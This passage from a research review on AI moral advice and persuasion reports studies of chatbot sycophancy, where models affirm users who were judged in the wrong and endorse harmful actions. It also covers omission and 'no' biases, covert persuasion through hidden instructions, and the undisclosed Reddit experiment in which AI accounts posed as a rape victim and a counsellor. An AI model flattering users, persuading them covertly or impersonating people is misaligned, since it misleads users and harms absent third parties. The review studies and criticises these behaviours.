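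An earlier test by the same team supports this explanation. For a week during the first month, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, even though the aim was as hidden as in the eight-week campaign. The campaign mainly lacked a sustained conversation about its topic.

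Fading also helps to explain why some experiments report lasting changes and others very small ones.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, outcome-based inclination | 2 weeks | *d* = 0.98 | *d* = 0.73 | 74% |
| Lyu and colleagues, rule-based inclination | 2 weeks | *d* = 0.90 | *d* = 0.53 | 59% |
| Velez and colleagues, views on social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 60% |
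| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy opinions | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 15% |

These rows suggest that an effect can be clear after two weeks and mostly gone within a year, though they can't be read as a single curve because the topics and measures differ. The fall in belief in conspiracy theories may be an exception. It hardly changed over two months, possibly because it rested on facts that people could keep using.

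Small studies that report a clear effect tend to overestimate it, because with 53 participants an effect usually has to look large to be statistically significant. The moral dilemmas were also about imaginary people. Participants had nothing to lose by agreeing that a stranger should break a promise to an uncle, whereas a voter may have defended a political position for years.

Reasons may persuade people mainly when they tell them something new. That would explain why arguments added little to advice about the footbridge or the laptop, even though factual claims appear to be what made AI more persuasive than debaters. Most people know little about the details of a policy or what a charity achieves with a pound, so a chatbot can give them many new facts about these, but it has few to offer about whether to keep a promise.

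Hidden political arguments had only a weak effect, but hidden influence could be stronger in moral advice. The chatbot in that experiment had to wait for an opening, while someone who asks an AI moral adviser whether to sell the laptop online has already provided one. They want an answer and will probably read all of it. A company that changed its adviser's hidden instructions would therefore be influencing people under conditions closer to those of the open conversation. Researchers could test this with volunteers who already ask a chatbot for personal advice, by randomly varying its moral stance for two months and then giving them dilemmas they had never discussed with it.

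## Tests of the moral advice that AI gives

An AI moral adviser is unlikely to correct a bias that its own advice contains. Most studies of AI moral advice have asked people to rate it, and in 2023 people already rated chatbots' advice about as highly as that of a well-known ethics columnist. Chatbots have done much worse when researchers reworded the same problem or asked about conduct that most people condemn.

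### Blind comparisons with an ethics columnist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a column in the New York Times. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) compared GPT-4's answers to 20 of these questions with his. One question came from a man with a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month. He had hidden it from his spouse, a doctor who works long hours. The version of GPT-4 was older than the columns, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers. The researchers showed it one of his other replies and adjusted its instructions until its answers had about the same length and format as his.

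The raters were people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. Some rated single answers from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful), and others picked the more useful of the two answers. The raters weren't told who had written each answer.

| Raters | Average rating of Appiah | Average rating of GPT-4 | Share of choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
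| Business students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

Only the online participants preferred GPT-4 by a margin too large for chance to explain easily. In a similar comparison published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found a clearer advantage for AI. According to Scientific American, 900 evaluators rated advice from the later model GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. However, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in that test.

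Meincke and colleagues put the original 20 questions to 642 new participants. People who saw only the questions wanted AI advice for 27% of them. Others read both answers, and chose the AI's 47% of the time when labels showed the source and 54% of the time when they did not. The rise from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the second said which answer was more useful. The gap between 47% and 54% is a fair measure of how much the label "AI" discouraged people from choosing an answer, since nothing else differed.

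### Why a high rating is weak evidence

Raters respond to how advice is written as well as to what it recommends. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and preferred GPT-4's to those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes that result to style. Terwiesch and Meincke removed some stylistic differences by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they suggest that its high marks could still result directly from training it to be agreeable.

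Appiah credits the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton. Such advice would contain whatever biases the culture shares. Suppose 80 of 100 raters think that causing a harm is worse than allowing an equal one, and that raters give a 6 to advice they agree with and a 3 to advice they don't. An adviser who shares the majority's view will average 5.4, and one who challenges it will average 3.6. The ratings would be the same even if the majority were wrong. Terwiesch and Meincke think averaging also penalises controversial advice. Two answers rated 1 and 7, they suggest, might help someone more than a single answer rated 5, because the person can ignore the bad one.

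Raters also judged how useful the advice would be to the person who asked. The doctor who doesn't know about the trust fund has an interest in the answer too, but no one rated it on the doctor's behalf. The raters saw each question in only one wording, so they could not have noticed if a different wording would have reversed the advice.

### One dilemma asked both ways

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for such reversals in four studies published in 2025. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how they began by giving 22 problems to 285 Americans and four language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models chose the altruistic option in these more often than people did. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether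 to report unethical practices. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did in these dilemmas, recommending doing nothing even when acting would have helped more people.

The later studies changed the wording of the questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem. A model might say no when asked "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" If it also says no when asked whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping, it has recommended both staying and leaving in the same situation.

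Omission bias can't explain this, because the second "no" recommends an action. To tell omission bias apart from a habit of saying no, researchers also have to change what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate. The table shows how three imaginary advisers would answer.

| Situation | Question | Always favours the roommate | Always favours inaction | Always says no |
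|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Leave it to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Stay on it? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Stay with them? | Yes | Yes | No |

Cheung and colleagues found that the models leaned towards both inaction and "no". An earlier version of their paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), reports that most of the models reversed their advice depending on how the question was worded, while people did not share the bias towards "no". One study of 491 people used everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the models, according to 404 Media.

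The models' altruism may largely reflect their preference for inaction. 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the models would choose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and people about 50%, and the whole difference would come from questions where altruism required no action.

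Saying no to both questions about the same call is the more serious bias, because it is a contradiction on any moral view. A preference for inaction can be consistent, since some people believe on reflection that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The tests show that these models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's do, but not that this view is false. Still, a designer who gave users one of these models to offset their omission bias would have made it worse.

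### Tracing the biases to chatbot training

To investigate the cause of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The first had only learned to predict text. The second had also received the training that turns such a model into a chatbot. The third, Centaur, had instead received further training on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version was strongly biased towards inaction and towards answering "no", while the other two were not.

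The difference probably comes from something specific to chatbot training. All three versions had learned from the same original text, so that text alone can't explain it, and further training in general can't either, because Centaur had that too. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't show which part of chatbot training is responsible. One possibility is that raters blame a chatbot more for recommending a harmful act than for recommending that someone let harm happen. The chatbot would then learn the raters' omission bias, and could exaggerate it.

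Maier concludes that asking people how good a model's answers are is not enough to detect such biases. Developers commonly train chatbots on judgements of this kind, and the comparisons with Appiah also relied on them.

### Do better models have fewer biases?

The answer may depend on whether a bias concerns beliefs or preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave classic questions from psychology to twelve models from four companies. Some questions tested beliefs, where a calculation gives the right answer. Others tested preferences, such as this pair:

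- You receive $1,000. Would you rather have another $500 for certain, or an even chance of another $1,000?
- You receive $2,000. Would you rather lose $500 for certain, or face an even chance of losing $1,000?

Both questions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second.

More advanced models reasoned better about beliefs but showed more human-like bias in their preferences. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten belief questions correctly, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct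 answers. Telling a model to think like a rational investor modestly reduced both kinds of bias.

Omission bias and in-group favouritism are closer to preferences than to mistaken beliefs, so these results suggest that greater capability alone might not remove them. But the questions were about money, and the models date from about 2023 and 2024. A newer study of omission bias suggests the opposite.

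In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the model is asked whether the driver should tell the friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model is asked whether the driver should stop the friend. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model favours inaction both times even though the deer is left to suffer in one version and dies quickly in the other. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

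| Model family | Omission bias in the smaller model | Omission bias in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 55% | 30% |
| Llama | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen | 27% | 17% |

The larger model did better in every family. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because the models may also differ in their training. The percentages overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. On these, omission bias averaged about 30% across the eight models, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

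The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to say no, because "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma. Cheung and colleagues found both tendencies, so the improvement in larger models could be in either.

A model that shows little omission bias can still show action bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed omission bias in only 6% of the dilemmas but action bias in 23%, the highest rate of any model. When Lee and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before answering, omission bias fell on average and consistent answers became more common, but action bias rose. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues think that once a model has leaned towards inaction, further reasoning may only justify that answer.

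*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which biases to remove is an ethical decision, because people's mental shortcuts often serve them well. Gigerenzer's objection to debiasing people therefore applies to machines too, but it is weaker against inconsistencies that serve no purpose. For example, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

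Models released in 2026 still have problems of this kind. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In each, a scripted user described a dilemma, gave one reason for an action and one against it, and asked what to do. Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The recommendation also reversed in 10% to 24% of cases when the user gave both reasons in one message instead of two. When the reasons came in separate messages, the models tended to give more weight to the later one.

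The same models passed other tests. Irrelevant remarks about the weather did not affect their advice, while relevant new facts generally did. The models can evidently distinguish the considerations that matter in a dilemma, but they give them inconsistent weight.

### Bias in summaries

An AI system can also frame a choice when the user asks only for information. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested five families of models in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. The models changed the sentiment of the original material in 26% of cases and emphasized material from earlier in the text in 10%. People were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

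Slanted summaries could distort the advice of the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, which would gather facts and apply the user's own principles to them. A donor might enter his principles carefully and then choose between two charities from summaries, one of which is more favourable than its source. Neither his principles nor a filter against immoral recommendations would correct that slant.

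### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is harder to detect in moral advice than in factual answers, where a researcher can check whether a model has agreed to something false. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it by how often a model affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of material:

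- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception and forgery

The writer of one forum post had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. Fortune (2026) quotes the most popular human reply, which was that the park's visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o sided with the writer and pointed to their intentions.

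The models affirmed the writer in 51% of the forum cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. For general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, while the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher. The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". Stanford University (2026) explains that this figure combines the general requests and the forum posts. It is a difference in percentage points, so it is larger than a 49% relative increase, which would raise a rate of 39% to only 58%.

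Two features of the method may make the models look worse, or at least less discriminating, than they are. First, the rates for general advice and harmful actions leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, that left only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. Second, the forum had judged against the writer in every post used. A model that condemned everyone would have had a perfect score, so a full test would also need posts where the forum had supported the writer.

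### What flattery does to the person who receives it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum, without knowing what the forum had decided, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a supportive or a critical model. The supportive model affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

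The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after support than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
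| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant things like apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. The supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

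In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, half of the participants believed that a person had written the reply, and the other half believed that an AI had. The first group rated the reply higher, but support and criticism changed both groups' judgements equally. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no difference to their judgements. People who saw the adviser as objective were influenced more, and participants often described the supportive models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

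The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from support making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. This matters most for the real conflicts. Forum users had judged the person to be at fault in each imagined case, but no one established who was to blame in the real ones. Some participants may have been treated badly, and criticism from a model could have led them to make an apology they didn't owe. The results show that people's view of their own conduct follows the adviser's, and a good adviser would support some people and criticise others.

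Even so, a system meant to correct bias has a serious defect if it habitually supports its users, because people in a dispute already tend to see it from their own side. The hiring manager who favours graduates of her own university would probably call this a sensible way to find people who fit in, and a sycophantic adviser would agree with her.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

People gave the supportive replies higher marks for quality, as one would expect if training on raters' preferences is a source of sycophancy. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose two replies are equally accurate, but raters choose the more flattering one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the usual mathematical description of this training, the model's odds of flattering change according to

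new odds = old odds × 1.5^(1/β),

where β measures how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model began at even odds and β is 1, it will end up flattering users 60% of the time, just as the raters would like. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it will flatter them 98% of the time. The program that exaggerated a slight human tendency to call faces sad did so for a similar reason.

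In this process, users give a reply high marks when it says they were right in a quarrel, and the roommate or spouse who never gets an apology doesn't rate it. Companies also gain when users come back, and participants said they were more likely to return after receiving support. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and recommend that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model is released. They did not train any models, so they inferred the cause from users' preferences.

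### The replies, and the evidence on newer models

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter from a researcher named Meng about the study. According to Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng noted that people are also likely to flatter one another, and warned that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and less usable. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right human comparison depends on the AI's role. They accept that any single comparison is imperfect, because people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and often use one system as all three.

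This exchange affects the 49-point gap more than it affects the experiments. Strangers on a forum are probably blunter than friends, so the gap might shrink if the comparison were with friends. The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones, so their results don't depend on how often people flatter one another.

Tennant and colleagues simulated conversations with models from 2026. In some of them, the user began by saying what they thought they should do. This moved the final advice of the GPT and Gemini models towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do), or 2% to 6.5% of the scale. In single cases the advice moved by as much as 1.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

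Those averages are small, but they don't show that newer models flatter less than the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested. Reasonable people disagree about these dilemmas, and the user stated an opinion once, whereas the forum posts came from people defending something they had already done. The models that moved most towards the user's view also used more language that justified it, including reasons that would let the user go ahead with a "clear conscience". A user who asked such a model to explain its advice would get an argument shaped by their own opinion, and might mistake it for independent support.

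## Surveys, usage records and trials outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the question and paid people to consider it. In ordinary life, people decide for themselves whether to ask an AI system what they should do, and researchers rarely see what they do next. Surveys, conversation logs and a few field trials give some idea of how often people ask for this advice and how it affects them.

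### How many people ask AI about right and wrong

Polls have mostly asked about related subjects. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information and one in ten used them for emotional support. In British polling by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal and relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

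Other polls measure trust in AI. Boulware (2026) reports in *Survey* that one in three Americans trust AI as much as a pastor. Christianity Daily's *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* reports that 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually. These figures are weak evidence of moral deference, because someone may trust a chatbot to explain a parable without letting it decide whether to forgive a brother.

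*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of Americans who use language models. In it, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. The 22% could overestimate or underestimate actual manipulation. Some of these people may have just disliked an answer, while other users may have been influenced without noticing, like the participants affected by Glickman and Sharot's biased program.

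### Religious people ask more often

For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. Respondents rated how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Those who prayed and attended services more often tended to seek this advice more often, even though religious institutions have often warned against using AI for spiritual guidance. The correlation was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked AI.

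Much of the link seems to come from a general habit of asking for advice. Religious participants also consulted friends, relatives and other non-religious sources more often about moral questions. In Zheng and colleagues' statistical model, this habit accounted for about 70% of the association in March and 45% in September. The belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over 20% each time, and the belief that moral questions have objective answers accounted for almost none of it.

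The finding about authority is the less secure of the two. More religious people granted chatbots more moral authority in both surveys, but in the September survey the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for age, education, income, social status and politics. The finding about habit may be inflated because participants rated how often they asked AI and how often they asked everyone else on the same scale, so people who tend to pick high numbers would strengthen the link. Because each survey measured everything at one time, neither can show that religion causes people to consult AI.

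The link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice was stronger among people who had easier access to other sources of such advice. For these believers, at least, chatbots may supplement human advisers rather than make up for a lack of them.

### What people ask, according to the logs

Conversation logs don't depend on what people remember or admit. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000, each from a different user. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives.

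An automated classifier sorted the requests into nine subjects, including ethics. The four largest were health, careers, relationships and money, with money the smallest of the four at 11%. Ethics therefore made up no more than 11% of the 6%, or about 1 in 150 conversations. This leaves out much moral advice, because the classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A conversation about whether to leave a sick partner, for example, would probably count under relationships.

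Anthropic's classifier found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was about twice as high when users pushed back against Claude's first answer. These figures are not comparable with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, which covered only forum users whom readers had blamed. Anthropic also used one of its own models to grade the conversations, and it could have the same blind spots as the models being graded.

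### Detecting when users hand over moral judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which users might be giving up their own judgement rather than just asking for advice. They studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Among other risks, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user delegates moral judgements to the AI, so that its values could override the user's own.

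The detection worked in three steps:

1. A small language model removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe", using written descriptions of each level.
3. The same model summarised what happened in the conversations it had flagged, and software grouped similar summaries so that researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

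The table combines the descriptions from Sharma and colleagues with the frequencies that Anthropic gives in its summary of the research.

| Level | What the user does | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 conversations |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
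| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgement, for example by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

Together, the three levels cover about 2% of conversations. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a large service can still have many of them. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily.

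The researchers validated the ratings against human ones, and over 95% fell within one level. This is a lenient test for a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones, which matter most. The screening model also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the next step. The frequencies are therefore better read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

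Typically, users in a quarrel asked "am I wrong" or whether a partner was manipulating them, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude had heard only one side, but it called absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and in some conversations divided up the blame in percentages. Nearly all of these users actively sought a verdict, and few disputed it. Claude could have asked what they valued in a relationship, as a Socratic assistant would, but it rarely did.

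Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received higher approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that the user had actually made a distorted value judgement or taken an action they regretted. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic can't say whether people's behaviour changed or only the mix of people leaving ratings.

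### What the logs leave out

In their main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which a user's value judgement had become distorted. This is weak reassurance, because their method depended on signs such as regret expressed in the same conversation, and a person whose values had really shifted might feel none. Regret over actions was easier to find. Some users sent a relative or former partner a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

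A log also leaves out what happens after the conversation. If someone asks whether to report a colleague and Claude says yes, the log doesn't show whether they did, whether they would have anyway, or whether they judged the next similar case better. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

Another limitation is that Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations, not people. A rate of 1 in 2,100 could mean that a few users hand over every moral decision they face, or that many users do it once during a bad week. Only the first pattern would give much reason to fear a loss of moral skill.

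Sharma and colleagues measure distortion against the user's own values. They regard an AI that substitutes its values for a user's, "however well-intentioned", as a risk to that user. By this standard, an AI that talked a hiring manager out of favouring graduates of her own university would cause a distortion if she sincerely endorsed that preference. Researchers can therefore use the logs to find excessive influence, but the logs were not designed to show when an AI has corrected a bias.

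### Reordering the posts people see on X

One field experiment tried to reduce hostility between groups. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the order of posts on X during the 2024 US election campaign. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension, and 1,256 completed the study. The results appeared in *Science* in November 2025.

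Each time a participant opened their feed, the extension sent it to the researchers' server. Software there picked out the political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 checked each one for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and resistance to working with opponents. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed anything, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

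After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered some feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts down by a number of places equal to

position × number of signs × 10.

A post in third place with five signs would therefore fall 150 places. The median participant viewed 94 posts a day, which means many people would never reach it. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts from the participant's own side. In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group kept its usual feed order.

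Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both results barely reached statistical significance. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties, but average feelings have cooled by only about 0.7 degrees a year. The paper's margins of error imply a small effect, with a *d* below 0.2. Reducing hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they were using X, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody measured whether the warmer feelings lasted beyond a day, or whether people treated their opponents any better.

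The experiment that made people colder raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%, while the other cut it by 91%, yet the two effects were about equally large. This may be because the extra posts were drawn from the most hostile available. A platform could use the same software to strengthen group animosity, probably with less effort than weakening it would take.

This way of reducing animosity gives people no new reasons to like their opponents. It resembles the hiring firm's silent reordering of applicants, except that participants had agreed to take part. They knew the extension was part of a study, but the researchers told them only the essentials about its purpose. 74% reported no effect on their experience of X. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern Global News that users "basically" couldn't notice the reranking. Jia also stressed that the team had removed nothing, because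 of concerns about censorship.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich were also investigating AI's potential "to reduce polarization in value-based political discourse", a university spokeswoman told the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). One of the project's studies took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

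Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used AI-written comments to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone. According to the team's own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), chance decided which of three kinds of reply each post received:

- a generic reply, based only on the post
- a personalised reply, for which another model read the writer's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics
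- a reply from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas

In each case, the system wrote 16 replies and a language model picked the best one. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and the account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

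Personalised AI replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. According to the draft, AI can be three to six times as persuasive as people.

That conclusion is too strong. The team randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but did not randomly assign them to AI or human replies. Every AI comment had been chosen over 15 others, while the human comments included hasty ones. The team also left out the 583 posts that were later deleted, more than half of the total. If none of those posts had led to a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been about 7%, still above the human rate but by much less. A delta is also a public courtesy as well as a report of a changed mind, and no one asked the posts' writers a week later what they believed.

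Readers may have given weight to some comments because the AI falsely claimed personal experience of the subject in its invented biographies. The experiment can't separate the effect of these claims from the effect of the AI's arguments. The profiling appears to have made almost no difference, since personalised replies did hardly better than generic ones.

#### Why people objected

The forum's rules forbade AI-generated comments, and the moderators had not given permission. Members who had invited others to change their minds had not agreed to be part of an experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that people might stop taking part in the forum if they suspected they were arguing with bots.

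The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study. They said that telling people AI had written the comments would have made it "unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead. Disclosure would have ruined a test of whether hidden bots can pass as people, and during the study no one on the forum said they suspected bots. But the defence is poor if the aim was to reduce polarisation, because chatbots that people knew were AI had already changed minds in laboratory experiments. Neither aim clearly required posting a false account of rape.

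#### How the university responded

At first, the university largely stood by the project. Its ethics commission told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that blocking publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the findings important.

Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

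The team's draft said the ethics committee had approved the study. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules fully, but its advice was not legally binding. The university said the committee would review such studies more strictly in future and coordinate with online communities before experiments began.

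### Comparing the X and Reddit experiments

| | X feeds | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were in a study? | Yes | No |
| Did they consent? | Yes, and they could withdraw | No |
| Did they know how the AI might influence them? | Only in outline | No |
| Who was in the comparison group? | Randomly chosen users with unaltered feeds | Other commenters, not chosen at random |
| What did researchers measure? | Warmth towards the other party, from 0 to 100 | Whether a comment won a delta |
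| What did they find? | About 2 degrees warmer or colder | 9% to 18% for AI, 3% for people |

The X result looks smaller but is much better supported. The effects can't be ranked by size, because an average change of 2 degrees could mean that everyone warmed slightly or that one person in ten warmed by 20 degrees, and a delta shows that someone changed their mind but not by how much.

The comparison undermines the argument that realistic research has to be secret. Participants in the X experiment agreed in advance, used their own accounts and saw real posts. Most still noticed nothing, so awareness of the study is unlikely to explain the result. The method also didn't need the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out. People willing to install researchers' software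 may differ from other users, which is a drawback of requiring consent. But skipping consent did more damage to the Reddit study, whose findings never went through normal publication.

### The missing evidence on moral skill

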